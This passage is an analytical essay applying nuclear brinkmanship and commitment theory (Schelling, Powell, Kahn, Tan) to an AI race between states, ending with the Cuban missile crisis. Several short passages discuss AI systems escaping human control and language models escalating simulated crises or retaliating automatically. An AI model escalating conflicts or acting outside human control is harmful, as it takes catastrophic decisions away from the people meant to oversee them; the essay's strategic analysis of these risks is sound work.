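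Talks are more promising, especially if they begin with what to measure. Anthropic proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well humans oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators much the same access as its own risk teams. If Chinese developers did the same, the two governments would at least have common figures to argue about. But they would have to keep revising the definitions as the technology changed. Anthropic has already reworded its own risk thresholds, and thezvi expects it to change them again, or find some other way around them, if a seemingly harmless model crosses one. A rival might reasonably regard such a change as another example of salami tactics.

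## Brinkmanship: competing by raising a shared risk

A racer facing an ambiguous red line doesn't know which of its steps will bring a strike. In Thomas Schelling's theory of brinkmanship, even the side making the threat doesn't know what will happen. Schelling wanted to explain how two states that can destroy each other can still pressure each other.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

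In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg observed that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would hurt whoever made them or be irrational. The threat of all-out nuclear war is the most extreme case. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side could credibly threaten to start such a war, so neither side's arsenal should give it leverage over the other.

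Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that a state can't credibly threaten to start a ruinous war, but it can credibly threaten to do something that might lead to one. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), retell his story of two mountaineers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel. The one less willing to risk a fall gives way.

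Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gives two conditions for the theory to apply. There must be an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and the steps they take to get their way must raise the risk of that outcome. The theory also covers states that are very reluctant to raise the risk but do so because they are even more reluctant to back down.

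Pauly and McDermott object that, unless a machine retaliates automatically, a leader still has to decide to use nuclear weapons, even after a pilot strays across a border or a warning system malfunctions. They attribute part of the risk to human psychology, because leaders may overreact to an accident, lose their temper, or misread something their opponent's subordinates did without orders. This makes the theory more realistic, but it also means the size of the risk depends on who is in charge.

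### The greatest risk a side will run

Let *v* be a side's payoff if it wins, *c* its payoff if it concedes and *d* its payoff in a disaster. If a side can win by running a risk *r* of disaster, its expected payoff from pressing on is (1 − *r*)*v* + *rd*. This is at least as good as conceding if *r* is at most (*v* − *c*)/(*v* − *d*), which is the gain from winning instead of conceding divided by the difference between winning and disaster. If *v* = 1, *c* = −1 and *d* = −10, the side can tolerate a risk of up to 2/11, or about 18%.

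| Case | *v* | *c* | *d* | Greatest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1 | −1 | −10 | 18% |
| Winning is worth more | 2 | −1 | −10 | 25% |
| Conceding costs more | 1 | −2 | −10 | 27% |
| Disaster is half as bad | 1 | −1 | −5 | 33% |
| Disaster is ten times worse | 1 | −1 | −100 | 2% |

Protection against a disaster can therefore make the disaster more likely. Powell argues that unless American missile defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because the country would press harder in a crisis.

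Small risks also add up. A side that takes five steps, each with a 5% risk of disaster, faces a total risk of about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If it tolerates a risk of only 18%, it would refuse to take all five steps at once. But it might accept three steps, with a total risk of 14%, because it expects its rival to yield after the third. If the rival doesn't yield, the side has already survived those three steps, and taking three more again carries a 14% risk. A government can therefore end up taking a total risk that it would have rejected at the start, even if it makes no obvious mistake along the way.

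### Why the more resolved side does not always win

Powell calls this greatest tolerable risk a side's resolve. If both sides know whose resolve is greater, there is no crisis. The less resolved side knows its rival will outlast it, so it does better to concede at the start than to run some risk and concede later. Crises happen when each side thinks it might be the more resolved.

An example shows why uncertainty is enough. Suppose A has the original values above and thinks B will either quit after one more 5% step or never quit. Unless the step ends in disaster, A then wins if B quits and concedes if B doesn't. The step is worth taking if A thinks B is more than about 24% likely to quit. B can make the same calculation about A, so both may hold on even though only one can win.

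Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the bids are risks. The side willing to run more risk wins, but both sides run the risk at which the loser drops out. If A would go up to 12% and B up to 7%, B drops out at 7%, leaving a 93% chance that A wins and a 7% chance that nobody does.

Each side usually bids well below its actual resolve. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk if victory were certain, but holding on a little longer only improves its chance of victory.

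A state's bid also depends on how tough it thinks its rival is and how tough its rival thinks it is. A very resolved state that overestimates its rival may therefore quit before a less resolved one with a reputation for toughness. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models a crisis as a sequence of moves and finds that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail, and can even leave it worse off on average.

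In the same model, better intelligence about a rival's determination can make a crisis less stable by correcting misperceptions. For example, one side might be giving way because it wrongly thinks its rival is much tougher. Once it learns that they are evenly matched, it has a reason to resist.

### On a ladder of sabotage, the shared risk is war

If one state sabotages another's AI project and the other keeps going, each new attack raises the risk of war. With the payoffs from the earlier three-move game, each side values winning 30 more than conceding and 515 more than war, so the highest risk of war it would accept rather than concede is 30/515, or 5.8%.

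Except in war, one side's gain in that game is the other's loss, so neither has an obvious advantage in resolve. This is dangerous, according to Powell's theory. Suppose the threatener secretly thinks domination would be twice as bad. It would then tolerate a risk of up to about 11%, and a racer that knew this would stop immediately. A racer that didn't know might carry on, and the threatener couldn't convince it by announcing how frightened it is, because a less frightened state would make the same announcement.

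Sabotage can raise the shared risk of war, but unlike pure brinkmanship it also does direct damage. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional threats in nuclear crises, describes a "power-risk tradeoff" in which actions that put more pressure on a target also raise the risk of escalation. It argues that a state can manage this tradeoff if it has a limited military option that would succeed without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. A cyberattack that reliably halted AI training without provoking retaliation would be such an option, and the attacker would have little need to rely on its rival's fear of war. The less reliable the sabotage, the more the threat depends on that fear.

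In a 2015 article, Powell adds this tradeoff to the theory of brinkmanship and finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. If the same is true of sabotage, a threatener facing a very determined racer would choose milder attacks, which are the least likely to stop it. Powell also finds that when using more power raises the risk more sharply, serious conflict becomes less likely and minor conflict more likely. Two nuclear powers might therefore often hack each other's AI projects but rarely bomb them.

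The ladder of sabotage fits the theory of brinkmanship fairly well. Both governments would regard a nuclear war as worse than giving in on most things, and both would see that missile strikes raised the risk of one. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a recent model of nuclear deterrence, also includes conventional wars that states fight over something they both want and that can escalate by accident. Most importantly, if the racer stops and the threatener leaves it alone, the danger recedes.

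### In the race itself, the shared risk is losing control

A race to build AI could also be a contest in risk-taking, even without sabotage. Each side tests its systems less thoroughly to go faster, and each increase in the danger gives the other side another reason to drop out. Hendrycks and colleagues call a race in which several powers accept a substantial risk of losing control "global Russian roulette". If two states each run an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

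By the formula for tolerable risk, an official who would accept up to a 10% risk of catastrophe to avoid losing must think that the drop from winning to catastrophe is ten times the drop from winning to losing. For someone who would accept only Arthur Compton's three in a million, it must be more than 300,000 times as large. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expresses the opposite extreme. If losing is as bad as dying, *c* equals *d*, and the tolerable risk is 100%. A government that believes this has nothing worse than defeat to fear, so brinkmanship can't work against it.

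In one respect, the AI race fits Schelling's idea better than a nuclear crisis does. Pauly and McDermott point out that somebody must still choose to fire nuclear weapons. An AI system that escaped control could cause a disaster that no leader had chosen.

### Tan's suicide region

Tan finds that the prospect of a shared catastrophe does not deter deployment. In the simplest version of the model, the first state to deploy AGI bears a cost *I*. With probability π, the system works as intended, and the leader gets a prize *V* while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise, both suffer a catastrophic loss *D*. The leader's expected payoff is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

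Suppose that *V* is 100, *I* is 6, *D* is 200 and π is 0.6. The leader's expected payoff is then −26 and the follower's is −80. A state with no rival would not deploy, because it would expect to lose 26. A state that expects its rival to deploy would go first, because −26 is better than −80.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 10 to about 143. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the top rises to about 277 and the bottom stays at 10. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't stop the race, but it widens the range of prizes for which racing is self-destructive. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

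The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If neither deploys, each gets 0. If both rush and are equally likely to be first, each can expect −53, halfway between −26 and −80. The outcomes then rank as they do in a stag hunt, from best to worst: both waiting (0), deploying alone (−26), both rushing (−53) and waiting alone (−80).

A state with these payoffs should wait if it thinks there is more than a 51% chance that its rival will wait too. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the required chance falls to about 20%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal to a state that thinks its rival might wait. Tan acknowledges a related difference from the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which covers whether to start racing. In Tan's model, the race has already begun and each side assumes its rival will accelerate.

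According to a version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute for general readers, "the rational move is to ignore the risk" because the danger is shared and the prize is not. This is true only of a state that no longer expects its rival to hold back. For the same reason, Tan is probably too pessimistic in predicting that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not by itself slow the race. If each side came to fear a full catastrophe more and knew that the other did too, both might find it easier to stop.

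Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. Under the first, anyone who deploys an uncertified system would forfeit a large deposit. Removing the suicide region entirely would require a deposit of twice *D*, which Tan concedes nobody could afford. A smaller deposit would still shrink the region. The second remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize, which would need to be about 48% with the numbers above.

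### When nobody can see the brink

Unlike the two mountaineers, AI developers can't see how close they are to the edge. Tan notes that neither the probability nor the severity of a catastrophe is observable in practice. If a laboratory quietly skips its safety tests, the danger rises, but its rival doesn't know and so feels no extra pressure. If the laboratory announces that it skipped them, it may frighten the rival, but it may also suggest that it is about to finish.

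Tan expects better monitoring to calm the early part of a race, since a leader that can see that no rival is close can take time over safety. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a state that learns that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. In Powell's model, they differ in how much risk they will accept, but they agree on how fast it is rising. Suppose instead that two states both tolerate an 18% risk, but one thinks each round of racing carries a 1% risk and the other thinks it carries 10%. The first would race for up to 19 rounds, and the second for only one. The less worried state wins, even if it is wrong. Leaders can misjudge the risk of nuclear war too, but they have decades of false alarms and accidents to study.

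A state that thinks it is the more careful developer has an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the state's own chance of deploying safely and its rival's. If a state puts these chances at 70% and 50%, and *D* is 200, the premium is 40. With *I* still at 6, the state should deploy first even if the system would earn it nothing. Both states can believe they are the more careful one, and in that case, the more each fears a catastrophe, the harder it will race. By the same formula, a state that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let it go first.

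Finally, conceding may not remove the danger. A state that gives way in a nuclear crisis can usually expect the risk of war to fall, but a state that drops out of an AI race is still exposed to whatever the winner builds. Suppose the original payoffs are 1, −1 and −10, and a state that concedes still faces a 10% risk of disaster. Conceding is then worth −1.9 instead of −1, and the highest risk the state should accept by pressing on rises from 18% to 26%. If conceding leaves the risk unchanged, the state should press on however large it is, as in Tan's result.

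How much conceding helps therefore depends on what the winner does next. A winner with no competitor close behind could slow down and test its system properly, in which case dropping out would make everyone safer. But the state that dropped out could no longer use a competing project to bargain for that caution.

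## Commitment tactics and the uses of seeming irrational

A contest in risk-taking favours the side that will run more risk, but a side can also win by making itself unable to give way. Herman Kahn illustrated this in *On Escalation* with a driver in a game of Chicken who gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and, once the car is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. He wins if his opponent is watching, but the two may crash if his opponent isn't watching or has just done the same thing.

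### Why it can pay to lose an option

In the original driving game, winning is worth 1, a draw 0, yielding alone −1 and a crash −10. If A throws away the steering wheel, A can no longer swerve, which B was counting on A to do. B must then choose between −1 and −10, so B swerves and A gets 1.

A commitment tactic has to be irreversible. If B suspects that A keeps a spare steering wheel under the seat, B has reason to drive on and wait for A to use it.

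B also has to see A throw away the steering wheel while B still has time to swerve. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviets build a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks them, but an American attack begins before they have announced it. Suppose A thinks that B is 30% likely to stand firm if it doesn't see A throw away the wheel. Swerving is then worth −0.3 to A on average. Throwing away the wheel is worth 1 if B sees it and −2.3 on average if B doesn't, so A should do it only if B is more than about 61% likely to see it.

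Finally, A has to act first, which gives both drivers a reason to hurry. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they are certain to crash. If each driver decides at the start whether to do it, without knowing the other's decision, and they play the ordinary game when neither does, this opening decision is itself a game of chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver throws away the wheel about 11% of the time. Compared with a game in which the wheels can't be removed, the overall risk of a crash rises from 1% to 2%, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.2.

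Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law. Shortly before a collision, often only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. When both sides dread a clash, he argues, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves this last chance to the other. Khrushchev reportedly conceded that Berlin wasn't worth a war to either side, but replied that it was the Western powers who would have to cross a frontier.

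The rival also needs a way out. The Greek commander Xenophon placed his own troops with their backs to an impassable ravine so they could not run, but when he attacked a hill he left the defenders an escape route.

### How states tie their own hands

Governments rarely have a way to commit themselves as firmly as a driver in Chicken who throws away the steering wheel, and in the Cuban missile crisis neither side was eager to take an irreversible step. Governments usually rely on weaker commitments, which make backing down more damaging or leave the decision to someone else.

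One substitute is a public promise. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa, or Taiwan. Schelling reads it as a ceremony that enlarged the US obligation, because afterwards the United States could not abandon the island without an intolerable loss of prestige. James Fearon built a formal model of the idea in a 1994 article on "audience costs", the political damage leaders suffer at home if they make a public threat and then back down. A public threat is informative because a bluffing leader would be more reluctant to risk that damage.

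In the driving game, if A promises not to swerve and breaking that promise carries a penalty of 1, A's payoff for yielding alone falls from −1 to −2. That raises the greatest risk A will run from 18% to 27%, but A would still swerve if it were sure B would stand firm. Only a penalty above 9 would make A prefer the crash. Audience costs therefore strengthen a side's resolve without making retreat impossible, and if both leaders make promises, both will hold out longer. Scholars dispute how large these costs are. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about its consistency with earlier threats.

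Loopholes weaken a promise. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers chose to interpret their commitment to the city as not requiring them to knock the wall down. Making too many promises also weakens them, because a country that passed a resolution for every small territory would, in Schelling's phrase, "cheapen the currency".

In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished tying one's hands from sinking costs. A promise ties a leader's hands because the leader is penalised only for breaking it. Mobilising troops sinks a cost because the money is spent in advance, which shows that the leader cares but doesn't make it any harder to retreat later. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The small garrison in West Berlin tied American hands. It couldn't have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers could die,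 Schelling writes, "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there".

A government can also delegate the decision to people with fewer qualms. In the 1960s some strategists proposed giving commanders in the field authority to use nuclear weapons, partly to make the Soviets expect military boldness instead of civilian hesitation. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an attack even if the government gave no order, and to treat any order to stop as false.

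Automatic retaliation would remove the decision to retaliate. Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the word "automatically". In October 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Both leaders were only describing what they would do, and could still have changed their minds. Kennedy's statement also clashed with his policy of keeping responses in proportion. Even so, Schelling thought the announcement must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a missile had exploded.

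### The rationality of irrationality

In the 1959 lecture where he discussed why threats are implausible, Ellsberg also listed four ways to make them believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, as Kahn's driver does, or put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down. He can leave the victim unsure which action would be rational for the threatener. Or he can appear irrational or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. Another lecture in the series was titled "The Political Uses of Madness", according to *Decision Theory*, a list of Ellsberg's work. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reported at the time that in a third lecture, on Berlin and Munich, he said the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia had depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats.

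Seeming mad can work even if the opponent thinks madness is unlikely. If a sane A would always swerve and a mad A never would, B's best choice depends on *p*, the chance that A is mad. B gets −1 by yielding and an average of 1 − 11*p* by standing firm, so B should yield once *p* is above about 18%. If a crash gives B −100 instead of −10, a 2% chance of madness is enough. The tactic is therefore most tempting where the disaster would be greatest, as with nuclear weapons.

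Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality", because the person using them gains by acting irrationally or by making others expect it. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he imagines a modern Hitler who tells his opponent that one of them has to be reasonable and that it won't be him. Kahn thought this would give a dictator with nuclear weapons a bargaining advantage, but that a democracy allied with other democracies could not use the method.

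Irrationality can also protect a leader from threats because, as Schelling points out, a threat can't work on someone who doesn't understand it. In the early 1950s, Western diplomats warned Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, that his dispute with a British oil company could ruin his country, but they apparently couldn't tell whether he understood them.

### Nixon's secret alert

The "madman theory" got its name from Richard Nixon. According to Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy*, Nixon believed the North Vietnamese would beg for an end to the war if they saw him as an out-of-control anti-communist with access to nuclear weapons.

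In October 1969 Nixon ordered a worldwide nuclear alert to frighten Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions. The armed forces raised their readiness for about two weeks, and near the end B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew long patrols over the Arctic. Nixon kept the alert secret from the American public but meant Soviet intelligence to detect it. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the episode in a 2003 article, *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, found that it failed to change Soviet policy on Vietnam. They also found that senior American commanders didn't know its purpose, which made accidents and misunderstandings more likely.

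Nixon's secret bomber alert did not bind him the way throwing away the steering wheel binds a driver in Chicken. He could call it off at any time, and the public couldn't punish him for backing down because it didn't know about the alert. Moscow also couldn't tell from the bombers' activity what it had to do to make them stop. One failure doesn't refute the theory, but a leader who hides a threat from his own public gives up one of the main ways to make it binding.

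### When a reputation for madness helps

Political scientists have since tested whether leaders with a reputation for madness get their way. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, separates leaders who seem to calculate rationally but want extreme things from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. She also asks whether the madness seems limited to one situation or part of the leader's character. She argues that the most useful reputation is for extreme preferences limited to one situation, because the rival can then expect that giving way on that issue will satisfy the leader.

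McManus's statistical work compares how disputes ended for leaders with and without a reputation for madness. An early version (McManus 2017) found that leaders with a strong reputation for madness won outright less often than those who seemed sane or only slightly mad. The published article, *Crazy like a Fox* (2021), finds that such a reputation harms general deterrence, meaning a leader's ability to discourage challenges outside a crisis. During a crisis, it sometimes hurts and may help under certain conditions. McManus later corrected a coding error that had affected all the article's main results, but most of the changes did not alter her conclusions.

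She favours a commitment problem as the explanation. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox* summarises her argument as saying that seeming mad makes a leader's threats easier to believe but promises of peace harder to trust, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. A saboteur has the same trouble convincing a rival that it will be spared if it complies.

This research can't settle the matter, because leaders don't acquire their reputations at random. A leader who seems mad may also pick harder fights or have fewer allies. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius*, avoids much of this problem by using five survey experiments, in which the researcher controls how mad a leader appears. In these experiments, seeming mad brought limited advantages against foreign adversaries and significant disadvantages at home that could cancel them out. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the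 theory than most earlier work provided. But survey respondents don't face the risks that governments do, so the results are weaker evidence of how governments would react.

Erratic behaviour alone is weak evidence that a leader is using the madman theory. In Nixon's case there is other evidence, including a memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. A government that contradicts itself about AI could just as easily be undecided or have advisers who disagree.

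### What could bind a state in an AI race

In the earlier three-move game, the racer continues and the threatener strikes without either having to commit itself in advance. Commitment tactics matter more for actions that a state would rather not take when the time comes, such as the racer's retaliation after a strike. Five tactics a racer might use differ considerably in how well they meet Kahn's conditions.

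| Tactic | Does it bind the state? | Can a rival see it? | Can private firms do it for the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared superintelligence project | Partly, since later leaders can cancel it | Yes | No |
| Vast fixed investment | It favours continuing with AI, but not with a recursion | Yes | Partly, if the state can't afford to let them fail |
| Fortified data centres | Weakly | Mostly, during construction | They can build them, but not defend them against missiles |
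| Pledge to retaliate for sabotage | Only as far as breaking it would hurt | The words, but not the intention | No |
| Retaliation by AI systems | Yes, if nobody can override them | Hardly | No, but they could provoke a conflict |

The American government has announced ambitions for AI but has made no binding promise to build superintelligence. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance". An executive order that November launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. A later president could revoke the order. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 also sets public targets, but for how widely people and businesses use AI.

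A declared superintelligence project would be easy to see. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large share of the leading researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. But yielding would mean letting the project finish, and a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy may not regard that as a way out. The announcement would then give the rival a deadline, because its last clear chance to strike would come before the project succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that the typical outcome would be extreme escalation.

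Large investments can make a racer harder to stop because money already spent no longer counts as a cost of continuing. In the three-move game, continuing under sabotage is worth 15. If the project costs 20, a racer that expects sabotage shouldn't start it. But once the racer has spent 15, finishing costs only 5 more and leaves a gain of 10. Data centres can also run ordinary AI services, though, so building them doesn't commit their owner to a recursion.

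Much of this investment is private. In January 2025 President Trump presented Stargate at the White House. Under this plan, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX would spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure over four years. The plan didn't oblige the government to race. Delaney notes that private American companies make many of the key decisions about AI, though he expects the government to become more involved if China resorts to sabotage.

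Companies could draw a government into a commitment it never chose. Schelling describes how the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to the exposed island of Quemoy, from which they would have struggled to retreat. The United States might have preferred not to defend the island, but it could hardly let its ally lose an army there. If enough of a country's economy depended on a few AI companies, its government might feel similarly obliged to protect them. But it would have legal power over them that Washington never had over Chiang, so the commitment would be easier to escape.

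Fortified data centres also show determination, but they do more to protect a state that is racing than to commit it to racing, and a rival might strike before they were finished. The 2025 Action Plan calls for military and intelligence data centres that can resist the most capable state attackers. Its stated reason is to protect sensitive government data, but a suspicious rival might see the data centres as preparation for a race.

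A standing pledge to retaliate for sabotage fills the gap in the three-move game more directly. Delaney lists it as a policy for people who would rather see the United States race than accept MAIM. Retaliation lowers the racer's payoff from 15 to −485, so to bind the racer completely, the penalty for breaking the pledge would have to exceed 500, which no speech could achieve. But the threatener in that game will accept only a 3% risk of war, so a pledge that it thinks has a 10% chance of leading to war would be enough to deter it.

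The same pledge could be disastrous against a more frightened rival. A rival that thinks domination is as bad as war will accept up to a 15% risk of war and attack anyway, so the pledge would raise the chance of war without preventing the attack. The pledge would also need a clear definition of sabotage. A promise to retaliate for every intrusion would soon prove false, while a promise limited to major attacks would leave room for smaller ones. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and an American pledge that excused repeated attacks would lose credibility in the same way.

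A government could give up its ability to reconsider retaliation by delegating it to AI systems, and still fail to convince a rival that it had done so. Kahn discussed a nuclear version, the doomsday machine, which he estimated would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion but dismissed as impractical, according to The New York Review of Books. Software would be cheaper, but a rival couldn't easily tell whether officials had kept a hidden override. Showing the rival the code might help it disable the system, and the government could change the code the next day.

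An automatic system also acts on its mistakes, and language models have sometimes escalated simulated crises. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of mistaking a fault for an attack, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so within a year and 41% within ten. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't cover cyberattacks, where automation is more likely to come first. A company whose automated defences struck back at a foreign intruder could start a confrontation that its government had not chosen.

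AI might instead help a state bind itself to restraint. Delaney suggests that the United States could write rules that forbid its models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a new AI without that safeguard. This would address China's fear of what a dominant America might do, whereas a pledge to retaliate makes that fear worse. But Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such tight limits on itself. China would also need a way to check that the most powerful model followed the published rules and that no other model existed without them.

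## How states behaved in nuclear crises

Theorists of brinkmanship have few real cases to learn from, and the one they use most is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. For years they lacked most of the American and Soviet governments' records. An essay in the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), published by a Cold War research project, criticizes political science models for having "rushed in where angels feared to tread". Historians now have recordings of President Kennedy's meetings and many Soviet documents. This evidence fits the model of chicken in some ways but not in others.

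### Thirteen days over Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began to install about 40 nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of Washington. According to *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place, and planned to then use them to force a settlement over Berlin. But an American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites in mid-October, about a month before the Soviets expected to finish.

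Kennedy's advisers at first discussed only an air strike on the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, a wider strike that would also hit aircraft, and an invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, then proposed a naval blockade. Accepting the missiles might have invited Soviet threats over Berlin, while an air strike might have led the Soviets to fire any missiles that already worked. On 20 October 1962 the advisers voted 11 to 6 for the blockade over an air strike. Kennedy announced it two days later and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles.

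The Soviets could defy the blockade, go on preparing the missiles already in Cuba, bargain, or withdraw. Khrushchev said publicly that his ships would ignore the blockade, but the Soviet leadership ordered the ships carrying the most sensitive cargo to stop or turn back. It had decided before Kennedy's speech not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, though it intended to look for a better deal. The Americans knew none of this. Khrushchev privately offered this exchange on 26 October, and the next day publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

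### The secret trade

On the evening of 27 October the president's brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Dobrynin reported the meeting to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy said the missiles there could be removed within four or five months if nobody mentioned it in public. He also warned that the United States would bomb the missile sites in Cuba if it had to.

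Accounts differ on how much of an ultimatum this was. According to Dixit and colleagues, the letter that Robert Kennedy delivered required an answer within 12 to 24 hours and threatened "drastic consequences". In Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy asks for an answer the next day but calls this a request, not an ultimatum. Either Dobrynin or Kennedy himself may have softened the message.

Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles. He seems to have decided this before the American offer reached him, which supports the view that he gave way mainly out of fear. The United States still honoured the offer, and the last Jupiter missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963 (National Security Archive, 2023). American officials presented the removal as modernisation, because submarines would replace the missiles, and promised Turkey more military aid.

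Kennedy hid the trade even from former presidents. According to the History News Network, he told Eisenhower hours after Khrushchev's announcement that "we couldn't get into that deal". His speechwriter Theodore Sorensen didn't admit until 1989 that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to conceal the trade. So when Schelling published *Arms and Influence* in 1966, the crisis looked much more like a plain American victory than it had been. The secrecy also spared Kennedy most of the audience costs that are supposed to keep leaders from backing down.

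### Events that neither leader ordered

The most dangerous day was probably 27 October. A Soviet commander in Cuba, who read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, shot down a U-2. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Fidel Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on American planes, and refused to cancel the order when the Soviet ambassador asked him to. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that if American planes began to fire back, they would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop.

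That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, had to surface among American warships to recharge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 shells fired from automatic cannons. The fullest account of what followed comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group (National Security Archive, 2022). The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

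Ketov was not on B-59, and none of the crew members who confirmed the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but when he discussed the incident publicly in 1997, he avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo, saying only that a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons, believing he was under attack. The story is probably true in outline, but nobody knows how close Savitsky came to firing or what Kennedy would have done if he had.

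Both incidents fit Schelling's idea that a crisis can get out of hand without anyone choosing war, but they affected the bargaining differently. Kennedy's advisers learned within hours that the U-2 had been lost, and the loss made both sides more anxious to settle. The Americans didn't know that B-59 had a nuclear torpedo, so that incident added to the danger without putting pressure on Kennedy to compromise.

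### How well chicken fits

In the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders dreaded a war, neither knew how far the other would go, and the risk rose until one of them publicly backed down. In these respects the crisis resembled a version of chicken in which the drivers can swerve at any moment and the chance of a crash keeps growing. Dixit and colleagues model it as such a game, with one round for each of the thirteen days. Each side gets 1 for winning and −1 for conceding, but doesn't know its rival's payoff from a disaster, which could be anywhere from almost 0 to −10. The risk of disaster starts at 1% on the first day and reaches 100% on the last if nobody has conceded. They calculate that the total risk over the crisis was near 60%.

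They stress that their inputs are guesses, and some look too high. The formula for tolerable risk implies that even the most cautious leader in the model would accept an 18% chance of nuclear war to win. They report similar results when the worst disaster is set at −20, but that leader would still accept a chance of almost 10%. The 100% figure for the last day also assumes that Kennedy would have invaded and that an invasion was certain to end in disaster, though he was willing to concede more than he did.

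People at the time disagreed just as widely. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and later at between one in three and even. Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between 0.1% and 1%, because they thought American nuclear superiority was so great that Khrushchev would have to back down. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates had been right, because he hadn't known how much control the leaders were losing.

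In the Cuban missile crisis both sides gave something up. This compromise is the main difficulty for chicken, because joint yielding is not an equilibrium of the game. Powell's model of brinkmanship doesn't allow for a compromise either, because it always ends with one side winning or with disaster. The bargain was lopsided, since Khrushchev retreated in public while Kennedy gave up obsolete missiles that he already wanted to replace. But a game in which each side can only yield or stand firm can't represent a blockade, a secret concession or a promise that takes six months to carry out.

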